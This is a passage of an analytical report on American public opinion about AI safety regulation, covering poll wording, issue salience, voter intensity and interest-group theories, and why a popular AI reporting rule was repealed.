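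The AI Policy Institute said it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question that produced the 78 percent figure did not follow this method. Its description of the safeguards mentioned bioweapons and AI escaping human control, but not slower innovation or competition from China. The figures between 59 and 71 percent are a fairer guide to support for domestic safety rules because those respondents had heard at least one reason to oppose them.

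The alternative offered can affect voters' answers as much as the arguments do. When voters could choose only between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with AI safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. Voters who choose a ban may often be objecting to the lack of rules.

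Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, which makes agreement bias much less of a problem because people have to choose between two proposals and cannot agree to both. In December 2025 they showed people pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, who would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across the seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The United States was among the countries where this preference was strongest, and left-right ideology made no difference to it.

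This is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than the 80 to 9 split Gallup found between safety rules and speed. The two measures are not directly comparable, though, because a conjoint experiment estimates how much one feature changes people's choices while other features also vary.

Good news about AI can also change opinion about regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating it. No one in these studies was asked to accept a specific personal cost, such as a higher monthly bill, so the results don't establish how much people would pay for safety.

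### Whether the parties moved apart

Republican voters had no single party line to follow. Trump opposed most AI regulation, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called AI a threat to the working man. In a test reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 44 percent of voters agreed with Hawley. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators, attributes the parties' early agreement on AI partly to the lack of established party positions.

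Voters' views on regulating AI also differed from their views on regulation in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll for a progressive advocacy group, asked people what worried them more about regulating business in general and about regulating AI. The parties were 34 points apart on business but only 9 on AI. Some Republicans may have decided that AI was a special case. Others may never have connected AI to their general views on regulation, and a leader who made that connection for them could perhaps have changed their minds.

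Pew's polling found the parties converging on concern about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025, compared with 59 and 46 percent two years earlier. If both trends continued, the parties would soon move apart, with Democrats more concerned.

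The national total does not show this movement. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026. Shifts in opposite directions cancelled out during that stable period, which made the concern look more settled than it was.

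In Pew's analysis, the parties' differences over regulation concern trust. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A single survey can't show whether the parties had moved apart since the revocation, but it does suggest that trust depends on who is president. In August 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Seven months later, under Trump, 38 percent distrusted the United States to do so. Pew worded the two questions differently, but the change is too large to dismiss. Some Republicans who wanted AI regulated may have felt safer leaving the matter to Trump than to the agencies under Biden.

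The AI Policy Institute's polls better show how policy preferences changed, because the institute asked similar questions in January 2025 and June 2026. Support for safety rules over no regulation rose from 74 percent in both parties to 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans. Support for a temporary ban over no regulation rose from 47 to 73 percent among Democrats and from 48 to 56 percent among Republicans. The institute's 2026 report calls partisan differences negligible and lists an 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in the study, but the gap on the ban was 17 points.

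The parties moved apart on the strictest option, though both shifted towards more control. Each poll included only a few hundred people from each party, and the wording changed slightly, so the smaller changes could be due to chance or the new wording. The results still give no sign that Republican voters turned against AI safety rules after Trump did.

### Caution without an agreed regulator

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, randomly selected from a national voter file. Eight in ten preferred careful development of AI, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters were divided over who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

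The three government answers add up to 61 percent, close to the 62 percent who chose government-led standards over company-led ones in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The Fox sample did not come from an opt-in web panel, so the match makes the institute's figure more believable. The 61 percent total also means that a large part of the eight in ten did not want legal duties on developers, or at least not ones written by politicians. Women and voters under 30 were more likely than others to favour caution, but tended to prefer that the industry oversee itself.

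The most solid finding is that around 60 to 70 percent of voters supported government safety rules after hearing a short objection. A serious opposition campaign would probably reduce that further. Support for background checks fell 16 points between Nevada's first poll and the vote, and the same drop would leave support for AI safety rules at about 45 to 55 percent.

Two of the earlier polls produced similar figures without a campaign. About half of voters supported California's bill and a third opposed it once they had seen the well-known names on each side. Opinion on limiting AI development split about the same way once people had considered the threat from China. These figures are probably closer to the level of support under pressure. As in January 2025, support was weakest for particular agencies and bills.

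## Salience: how AI ranked among voters' concerns

Polls on AI safety rules recorded what people thought once a pollster had brought up AI, so support from half the electorate didn't necessarily mean that half would be annoyed if a president dropped the rules. If two voters favour safety tests, but one thinks about AI every week and the other only during the survey, they count equally towards stated support. A president who cancels the tests will probably annoy only the first.

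Voters differ in how salient AI is to them compared with other issues. This matters because a voter has only one vote in each contest to cover every issue. Salience doesn't depend on which side a person takes, since someone who strongly opposes AI rules can think about them constantly. It also doesn't guarantee action, because a person can worry about AI every day without giving up anything to change AI policy.

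### Three ways to measure it

Pollsters measure salience in three main ways. The oldest is an open question that respondents answer in their own words, such as the one Gallup has used since the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Other pollsters ask people to choose from a fixed list or to rate one issue at a time for importance or urgency.

The polling method strongly affects which issues people name. Pew Research Center asked 3,554 adults which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). About half answered in their own words, and the rest chose from a list of five issues or "other". The table shows the results in percent.

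| Issue | In their own words | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27 | 47 |
| Immigration | 7 | 14 |
| Healthcare | 4 | 19 |
| Foreign policy | 4 | 5 |
| Technology or AI | 2 | Not offered |
| Education | 1 | 5 |
| No issue named | 27 | 2 |

The share of people who chose healthcare from the list was almost five times the share who named it in their own words. Many people who couldn't think of an issue evidently chose one when they saw the options. A list can also understate concern about an issue that the pollster leaves out. People could write in AI under "other", but too few did for Pew Research Center to report it separately.

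Ratings produce the highest figures because respondents can call everything important. In September 2024, Gallup (2024) asked registered voters how important each of a series of issues was to their presidential vote. Ninety percent called the economy extremely or very important, compared with 85 percent for democracy and 83 percent for terrorism and national security. But when Gallup (2026) asked its open question in July 2026, terrorism and national security each got 1 percent. Although the surveys were almost two years apart, public opinion would have had to change remarkably to explain that difference.

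### Importance and problems

The open question may not measure importance alone, even though its unprompted answers make it look like the purest of the three measures. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (a 2003 working paper that became a journal article in 2005) that the question mixes up how important an issue is to a person with how much of a problem it is at the moment, meaning how far current policy or conditions are from what the person wants.

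In Wlezien's model, person *i* gives each issue *j* a weight, *b*, and the weights add up to 1. The size of the problem is the distance between what the person wants, *S*, and what the person is getting, *Q*. In the simplest version, multiplying the two shows how large an issue looms as an "important problem":

*IP*<sub>ij</sub> = *b*<sub>ij</sub> × |*S*<sub>ij</sub> − *Q*<sub>j</sub>|

When asked for the most important problem, a person names the issue with the highest product of weight and distance. Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.3. If the distances are 0.8 for the cost of living and 0.9 for AI, the products are 0.40 and 0.27, so the voter names the cost of living. If prices then settle and the distance for the cost of living shrinks to 0.3, its product falls to 0.15 and the voter names AI, even though their view of AI hasn't changed.

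Wlezien found this pattern in Gallup's results from 1973 to 2000. He used economic indicators to measure economic problems and Americans' dislike of Russia to measure threats to national security. Together, these measures explained about 73 percent of the variation in how often people named the economy, and just under 60 percent for foreign affairs. When the economy got worse, fewer people named defence, even though a weaker economy did not make the country safer.

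Changing the question to ask for an "issue" instead of a "problem" has not solved this, because people give strikingly similar answers to both versions (Jennings and Wlezien 2011, *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*). Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found that people often named issues that were prominent in Britain's 2005 campaign without knowing especially much about them, so some may have been naming whatever was at the top of the national agenda rather than their own priorities. American politicians seldom put AI at the top of the agenda, so its absence from people's answers partly reflects what politicians chose to talk about.

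A low figure for AI therefore doesn't prove that people thought it unimportant, since high prices could have crowded it out. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup lets people name more than one problem, and its July 2026 answers added up to 133 percent. In Pew's open question, 27 percent of adults named no issue, so they could have named AI without leaving out another concern. Satisfaction with AI policy is not a good explanation either, because most people in Pew's 2024 survey feared that regulation would not go far enough. In Wlezien's terms, many people saw a gap between the rules they wanted and the rules they had, but probably gave it little weight.

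### From the 2024 campaign to the revocation

The economy dominated the 2024 campaign. In Gallup's October survey (2024), 43 percent of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important, including 21 percent who named the economy in general and 14 percent who named inflation. In AP-NORC's *The economy tops voters’ minds as they consider their vote* (2024), about eight in ten registered voters called the economy one of their top issues, compared with over half for healthcare and about a third for climate change.

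Gallup's published results have no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which would also cover complaints about phones or social media. According to Gallup (2025), nobody gave an answer in this category in August or September 2024, and fewer than 0.5 percent did in each month from October to January. The January interviews ended five days before Trump revoked Biden's order. The share was still below 0.5 percent in February and March 2025, according to Gallup's later figures (2025).

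In a sample of 1,200 people, 0.5 percent is six people. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under other headings, such as unemployment, but this could not have hidden a major public concern. Miscellaneous non-economic answers totaled 5 percent in January 2025, and it's very unlikely that most were about AI.

These salience figures are the most relevant to the rollback because they show what concerned the public when Trump made the decision. About seven in ten voters had supported the order when pollsters described it to them, but fewer than one adult in 200 mentioned technology of any kind when Gallup asked about the country's problems.

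### The rise to 1 or 2 percent

By 2026 AI had become a more familiar political subject, partly because of local fights over data centers. Yet in April, Feiner (2026) reported in *AI backlash is coming for elections*, an article for The Verge, that it still wasn't among the issues people brought up first. Ipsos had found that more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow down. But Alec Tyson, a lead pollster at Ipsos, said that when his firm simply asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centers were not rising to the top, "at least not yet". He thought the economy and immigration left little room for another issue.

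Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more optimistic. He told Feiner that pollsters had never seen an issue rise faster than AI, and that voters cared a lot once someone connected it with prices or jobs. Carson also helps run a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so he has an interest in persuading politicians that the issue can win votes. He describes something closer to latent opinion than to salience. Latent opinion is a view that voters do not act on now but would if an event or an opponent drew attention to it.

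Polls over the next few months found AI near the bottom of people's lists of concerns, except when pollsters asked about it on its own. The table gives the results in percent. Navigator Research is a progressive polling project, Echelon Insights is a firm founded by Republican pollsters, and Gallup's figure covers all answers about computers and technology.

| Pollster, 2026 | What people did | Figure for AI |
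|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | Chose the top priority for Congress from a list | 1 |
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the country's biggest issue from a list of 16 | 1 |
| Pew Research Center, July | Named an issue for candidates to discuss | 2 |
| Gallup, September | Named the country's most important problem | 1 |
| Fox News, May | Rated the urgency of AI regulation alone | 77 |

The Navigator figure comes from Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which polled 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts. AI tied with housing, one point behind the conflict with Iran. The four previous surveys, from February 2025 to February 2026, did not offer AI as an option. As a result, the surveys can't show a trend, but the omission suggests that the pollsters had not expected many people to choose AI.

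Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) also let voters name a second issue. Three percent chose AI, bringing its combined total to 4 percent. That was level with taxes and drug abuse and two points above abortion. The cost of living had 46 percent.

Pew's report shows only issues that at least 4 percent of registered voters named, so it omits AI. In the detailed results for all adults, 2 percent named technology and AI, the same share as crime and one point more than education and the environment. Although 2 percent is low, politicians hardly regard crime or education, which ranked no higher, as issues they can safely ignore.

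AI probably rose a little among voters' concerns. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the technology category reached 1 percent in April 2026, fell below 0.5 percent for three months, and returned to 1 percent in August and September. Nobody had mentioned it in the same months two years earlier. But Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so a handful of extra respondents can move the category from below 0.5 percent to 1 percent.

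### Urgent when asked

The 77 percent in the table comes from a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the poll, 40 percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent. Voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to give one of these answers (84 percent to 69 percent).

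This figure and Pew's 2 percent can both be accurate. A voter may consider AI regulation extremely urgent and still want candidates to talk about grocery prices, and respondents to the Fox question did not have to choose between the two.

The share who answered "extremely" is more informative than the total. In Gallup's September 2024 ratings, 52 percent called the economy extremely important to their vote, 49 percent said the same of democracy, and 45 percent of terrorism and national security. The 40 percent who called AI regulation extremely urgent in the Fox poll is not far below these, although "urgent" and "important to your vote" are different standards and the polls were 20 months apart. The Fox result suggests that people took AI regulation seriously, but it doesn't show that they thought about it often.

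Ratings like these are also a poor guide to how people vote. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, used a 1979 pilot survey and the 1980 National Election Study and found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they had rated as important. Wlezien was also skeptical of importance scales, writing that they barely distinguish one issue from another. The same caution applies to the 81 percent of voters in Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* who called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs.

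Even a voter who put AI first would have had trouble knowing which party to support. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23 percent agreed with the Republicans and 22 percent with the Democrats. Among the other eleven policy areas, the highest share agreeing with neither party was 33 percent, on the budget deficit. Carson similarly told Feiner that candidates had not yet clearly distinguished themselves on AI.

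Congressional staff seem to have judged the public's priorities fairly accurately. In April 2026, senior staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) chose the three issues they thought would matter most to midterm voters. Six percent included AI or data centers, and 93 percent included inflation. The share choosing AI was similar among Democratic staffers (7 percent) and Republican staffers (5 percent). Politicians act on what they expect voters to care about, so the staffers' view of AI may have mattered as much as the voters' own.

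Those expectations could have quickly become outdated. Fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans named war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem in February 2026, but 8 percent did in April. Attention can fade just as fast. The share naming guns reached 5 percent in September 2024, the month of a school shooting in Georgia, and fell below 0.5 percent in October. A serious AI accident could presumably have made Trump's decision look much riskier, but none drew public attention to the missing reports in early 2025.

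### Whether salience makes policy follow majorities

Research on American states suggests that elected officials often don't do what majorities want, so Trump's decision may not need a special explanation. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion in each state with the state's actual policies. They covered 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, healthcare and education. National polls include too few people from most states to measure opinion there directly, so they used a statistical method to estimate each state's support from national surveys.

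Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Public opinion still mattered, because states with more support for a policy were more likely to have it. Both findings could be true if, for example, states adopted a policy only when at least 70 percent of residents wanted it. States with the most support would then have the policy, but states where 60 percent wanted it would not.

Salience was one of the strongest influences on whether the majority got its way, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later article using newer data on seven prominent health and immigration policies, confirmed that policy often failed to match majority opinion, but found that the gap had narrowed somewhat on these issues. States were also more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was larger.

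Other researchers have found similar rates. Matsusaka (2025) cites several studies in which specific policies matched majority opinion about half the time, and found that legislators voted with the majority 66 percent of the time. The defeat of a popular AI rule is therefore not very unusual. AI safety rules had the large majority that seems to help a policy pass, but they lacked salience.

We can't tell from the state research how much it would have helped if the AI order had been more salient, though. Lax and Phillips compared different issues, and prominent issues differ from obscure ones in many ways. For example, politicians may give more publicity to issues on which they already agree with the majority. A state's policy can also conflict with majority opinion simply because the legislature fails to pass a bill. Trump had to act to end the reporting duty, but he needed only his own signature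 and didn't face the delays and compromises of a legislature.

Evidence on salience at the national level is weaker. Wlezien tested whether changes in US defence spending followed public opinion more closely when more people named defence as a major problem. Between 1973 and 1994, spending followed opinion, but the number of people naming defence made no clear difference. When he removed the part of those answers that reflected the economy and the Soviet threat, the result moved in the expected direction but fell just short of statistical significance. The test covers only 22 years and one issue. Defence is also a permanent and expensive part of the federal budget, so politicians probably pay attention to public opinion on it even when few people name it as a major problem. They had far less reason to follow opinion on a new reporting rule that affected a handful of companies.

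An issue can also rank low nationally while a small group cares a great deal about it. Fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem in July 2026, yet politicians have long been wary of angering gun owners.

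## Intensity: who cared enough to act

Politicians fear gun owners because many gun owners will write letters, give money or change their vote over a single proposal. They care intensely about the issue even when it has little salience. A gun owner may go months without thinking about gun laws, then spend a weekend phoning legislators when someone proposes one.

A "strongly support" answer in a poll is weak evidence of intensity because respondents can strongly support many policies without having to choose between them. But a voter who backs a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI may have to accept positions on taxes or abortion that the voter dislikes. In *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, Hill (2022) treats intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy compared with other political considerations.

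### The people who write letters and give money

On any given issue, few people care enough to act. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, described the American public as many small issue publics, each made up of people who care passionately about one issue. Most Americans belong to very few of them, and which ones depends on their interests, values and social identities. Members think about their issue often, see rival presidential candidates as far apart on it, and use it to choose between them. Their opinions are also stable for years, unlike the random answers that Converse found.

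Krosnick's conclusion about voting is hard to reconcile with Niemi and Bartels, who found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they rated as important. This disagreement is a good reason to look at what people have done as well as what they say matters to them.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this for gun policy in the late 1970s. They were trying to explain why legislators kept failing to require a police permit for buying a gun even though most Americans wanted the requirement, which they called the gun control paradox. Schuman repeated the survey in 2011, and Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox* (2013) reports that 57 percent favoured permits and 43 percent opposed them.

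Schuman measured the strength of these opinions in three ways. He first asked how strongly people felt about gun permits compared with other public issues, and supporters reported stronger feelings than opponents. He then asked how important a candidate's position on permits was to their vote for Congress, and opponents rated it somewhat more important. Finally, he asked whether people had ever written to a public official about permits or given money to an organisation concerned with the issue. Thirteen percent of opponents had done both, compared with 3 percent of supporters.

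This difference was large enough that more opponents than supporters had both written and given money, even though supporters were the majority. Among 100 typical respondents, about two of the 57 supporters would have done both, compared with five or six of the 43 opponents. A legislator who judged opinion by these activists would have thought opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

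This pattern also persisted. The political scientist John Sides compared the 1978 and 2011 surveys in Washington Monthly and found that opponents were far more likely to act in both years. The gap was wider in 2011, although the interviewing methods had changed. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at a Connecticut school, Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group involved in gun policy, compared with 5 percent of those who put gun control first.

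Contexts concludes that pressure from opponents explains much of why legislatures didn't pass popular gun laws. This is plausible, but the surveys recorded only what people remembered doing, not how legislators responded. Activism also can't be the whole explanation, because Maine's voters rejected background checks in a referendum, where a letter-writer's vote counts no more than anyone else's.

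It's also unclear how many of the activists acted on their own initiative. Of the opponents who had both written and given money, 34 percent belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, compared with 4 percent of other opponents. The NRA may have pushed its members to act, or people who already cared may have joined it.

### Why a candidate might side with the minority

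Hill argues in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) that a candidate who wants only to win votes may have good reason to side with an intense minority. The people who care most about an issue are the most likely to reward a candidate for agreeing with them, while a mildly interested majority will probably vote on something else. In the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, Hill deliberately leaves out donors, unfair electoral rules and other usual explanations to show that intensity and competition for votes are enough to explain why a majority doesn't get its way.

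The version in Hill's article has two candidates, three voters and one yes-or-no policy. Two voters want the policy and the third opposes it. Hill assumes that a voter who gets their way receives a payoff of 1 if they care little and more than 2 if they care intensely. A random element represents everything else that affects a vote, so a candidate who takes a voter's side is more likely, but not certain, to win that vote. The increase in likelihood is larger for voters who care intensely.

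Suppose the intense payoff is 5 and the random element is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 10. If both candidates side with the majority, each can expect 1.5 of the three votes. If only the third voter cares intensely and one candidate switches to that voter's side, that candidate's chance of winning the third vote rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of winning each of the other two falls from 50 to 45 percent. The candidate can then expect 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.65 votes, so switching gains votes even though two of the three voters dislike it.

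The candidate usually adds up the intensities on each side and goes with the larger total. Two mildly interested voters total 2, so Hill counts an intense voter as more than 2. If one of the majority voters also cared intensely, the majority's total would be 6 against 5, and the candidate would stay with the majority.

Candidates can't see intensity directly, though, and anyone can claim to care. Hill argues that people prove they care by giving up time or money, for example by spending an evening at a public meeting or making a donation. In his model, the action has no direct effect on the result, but candidates learn from it whose votes depend on the policy.

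A quiet majority can mean different things in the model, depending on the outcome. When candidates believe that intense voters are rare, the intense minority may be the only group that acts. In another outcome, intense voters on both sides act, so candidates can take silence to mean indifference. In a third, part of the majority never acts, but candidates still give its views some weight because they believe that many voters care intensely. People who supported AI safety rules may therefore have cared about them despite staying silent, but their silence gave Trump no evidence that they did.

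In a review of Hill's *Frustrated Majorities* that shares the book's title, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) question whether politicians know as much as he assumes. In his model, candidates know which policy each voter wants and are unsure only how much the voter cares. Real politicians often misjudge what the public wants, partly because they rely on the people who contact them. A legislator whose mail comes mostly from opponents of a rule may conclude that most voters oppose it. Siding with those opponents would then be a mistake about public opinion rather than a strategic choice.

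Goidel and colleagues also ask how to compare the effort of sending an email with the expense of a donation, and what to conclude about people who can do neither. A billionaire's large donation may reflect less intensity than a cleaner's small one. They add that Hill blurs intensity and salience, which differ because a voter can feel strongly about abortion and still vote based on the economy.

### Winning without an angry minority

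A popular rule can also lose when few voters are angry about it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in 1965, and *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) discusses it using the example of clean air. Millions of people each gain a little from cleaner air, whether or not they helped campaign for it. Each can therefore leave the work to others, and if everyone does, nobody campaigns. The costs fall on a few companies that each have a lot to lose and are already organised.

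The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this idea by asking who bears a policy's costs and who receives its benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) describes Wilson's four types of politics, shown in the table.

| Who bears the costs | Who gains | Wilson's name |
|---|---|---|
| The public at large | The public at large | Majoritarian politics |
| A small group | Another small group | Interest group politics |
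| The public at large | A small group | Client politics |
| A small group | The public at large | Entrepreneurial politics |

The reporting duty in Biden's order was entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies had to report while any gain in safety would have gone to everyone. Rules of this kind usually need a champion to act for people who aren't organised, and Biden's administration took that role itself. Repealing the duty was closer to client politics, because a few companies no longer had to report and the whole public lost whatever protection the reports provided.

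DeLong relays an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Nobody could say in January 2025 whether a report to the Commerce Department would ever prevent a disaster, and it is even harder to organise people around an uncertain benefit than a small one.

Olson's argument is also incomplete, because environmental groups did organise. In 1989 about 70 percent of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvements must continue regardless of cost, while fewer than 20 percent disagreed. That split is close to the 69 to 15 split on Biden's AI order. But the environmental majority had organisations that could turn its views into pressure, and Melnick describes how these groups forced companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control.

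Some of these groups started with grants from large foundations, and many later relied on small donations from people who wanted to save a forest or stop a particular politician. Their staff accepted low pay for the same reason. Their power in Congress, however, came mostly from threatening to mobilize voters who supported the cause but paid little attention to it.

Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, had shown how to do this. He labelled legislators' votes as for or against consumers, journalists spread the labels, and rival candidates used them. He therefore didn't need to organise consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing it again was often enough. Environmental groups copied him by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records. In 1996 Republican pollsters warned that attacks on environmental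 programs were seriously hurting the party.

The environmental case is the best evidence that a large but inattentive majority can hurt politicians who oppose it. The comparison is imperfect because Americans had heard about pollution for decades and could often see or smell it. But it suggests that supporters of AI regulation in 2025 lacked someone who could make legislators afraid of the 69 percent.

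Business does best when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on who can buy and control companies in Europe and Japan, a subject that matters a great deal to managers but interests few voters. He found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, mainly through skilled lobbying and legislators' willingness to defer to them, rather than through campaign donations. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

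Research on the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, suggests the same thing. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber took a position and found that it tended to lose unless the public was on its side. The magazine argues that issues that unite all of business are often prominent, which gives politicians more reason to listen to voters. Culpepper's follow-up article, *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, concludes that business still wins quietly on obscure issues, even in an age of populist politics.

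The reporting duty Biden imposed was popular but very obscure. Trump had openly promised to repeal it, but so few people noticed that the effect was much the same as if he had kept the plan quiet.

### Whether ordinary voters have any influence

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made a much more sweeping claim in 2014. They used Gilens's data on 1,779 policies that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each policy, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years.

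Gilens and Page found that each income group's preferences, considered separately, were related to what the government did. But when they estimated the influence of middle-income and rich citizens together, the preferences of middle-income citizens made almost no difference. They concluded that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. If they were right, this would be enough to explain the defeat of a popular AI rule.

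Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of middle-income people and the rich agreed on 1,594 (89.6 percent). On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a 53 to 47 percent split that could easily be due to chance. The rich had a clearer advantage in getting new policies adopted. A policy that only the rich wanted passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for one that only the middle wanted.

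The newest reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), is more technical and more damaging. It examines Gilens's practice of looking only at policies where support among two income groups differed by more than ten points. This practice mixes policies the rich liked more, which passed more often, with policies the poor liked more, which passed less often. Within each set, policies were more likely to pass when more poor people supported them. Combining the sets hides that relationship, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

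The preferences of middle-income and rich people are so similar, with a correlation of 0.94, that Enns could not tell from the data whose preferences count. He therefore does not claim to have shown that the government listens to everyone equally. He treated the public as a whole and compared its influence with that of interest groups. Both mattered, with estimated effects of 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between public opinion and business groups was small enough to be chance.

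These results suggest that a popular AI rule could still lose, but they don't support the idea that the public's view counts for nothing. Describing the repeal as a victory of affluent citizens over the middle class also makes little sense. In the Maryland survey, people with a postgraduate degree were the most supportive of government tests for AI. And the "rich" in Gilens's data are not especially rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might make in Bakersfield, California. A venture capitalist who can discuss AI policy with a presidential candidate over dinner belongs to a far smaller group, whose influence Gilens's data can't measure.

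### Who acted on AI before January 2025

Hill's explanation would require a very intense minority of voters who opposed AI safety rules. Biden's order had 69 percent in favor and 15 percent against, so in Hill's model the average opponent would have needed to care more than 4.6 times as much as the average supporter to tip the balance. The choice between safety mandates and no regulation split 73 to 7, which raises the figure to more than ten times. In *Model Extensions*, Hill shows that a candidate might side with an intense minority of any size, so this is possible in theory.

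The gun surveys allow a rough estimate of such a minority's size. If supporters and opponents of the AI order had been as active as supporters and opponents of gun permits, about 2 percent of voters on each side, or a few million people, would have both written to an official and given money. Even an imbalance in activity as severe as the one on guns would only have produced a tie, because the majority on AI was so much larger.

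Neither side showed any sign of having several million activists, and fewer than half of Republicans favoured repealing Biden's AI order even when a pollster brought it up. Many Republicans were intensely hostile to Biden and may have welcomed the repeal just because the order was his, but they would probably have been as pleased to see him lose an order on any other subject.

The imbalance was among organised groups, especially in their access to Trump. The 69 percent in the AI Policy Institute's poll were about 780 people who answered yes to a question. On the other side, the investors Andreessen and Horowitz had discussed AI policy in person with Trump when he was a candidate, which hardly any of the order's supporters could have done.

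People who wanted AI safety rules also had organisations, but Trump did not need to fear them. The labor groups, civil rights groups and researchers who had dealt with Biden's officials lost most of their access on 20 January. AIPI planned, somewhat like Nader, to build relationships with lawmakers and use polls to put pressure on them. But its published plan did not mention recruiting members, and polls put little pressure on lawmakers when the group presenting them can't deliver votes.

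The industry was divided. The largest AI companies had already promised to do some of what the order demanded, and the loudest opposition came from investors. Some critics of regulation suspect that big companies like rules because rules burden their smaller rivals. Melnick describes the general pattern with Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that gained when the law closed bars on Sundays, the first morally and the second financially.

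That suspicion doesn't fit the reporting duty very well. The computing threshold exempted almost every start-up and applied to the companies with the most money, though it would have covered more developers as computing became cheaper. The division in the industry also left the duty without strong defenders, because a company already testing its models had little to gain from fighting for a law that made it report the results.

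Organised access still doesn't explain where the repeal came from. Trump first promised the repeal in December 2023, more than half a year before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. Their support gave him a reason not to drop the promise, and may have helped it survive, but it probably began as an attack on Biden. Olson, Wilson and Culpepper better explain why nobody stopped him. The people who would benefit from the rule were spread across the country, few of them knew it existed, and no organisation could threaten him on their behalf.

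### What voters said about candidates

AIPI tried to find out whether AI could affect how people vote. In its January 2024 poll, 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate in their district who supported regulating AI because of its large risks. The other 24 percent preferred a candidate who wanted the government to leave AI alone because of its potential economic benefits. Among Republicans, 71 percent chose the candidate who supported regulation. Colson called the results a "wake-up call for elected officials".

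The question about candidates is a poor measure of intensity. The two hypothetical candidates had no party and no position on taxes, abortion or immigration, so respondents could choose on AI alone without giving up anything else they wanted. In the same poll, 77 percent wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, almost exactly the share who chose the candidate who would regulate it. The question seems to have measured the same stated support again.

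AIPI also showed voters unattributed statements about AI by real politicians and asked whether each statement made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Statements about responsible regulation did best, and dismissive remarks by the Republican senator Ted Cruz did worst. Hiding the names is useful for testing a message because it keeps party loyalty from influencing voters' reactions, but party loyalty is one of the main obstacles to an issue changing votes in a real election.

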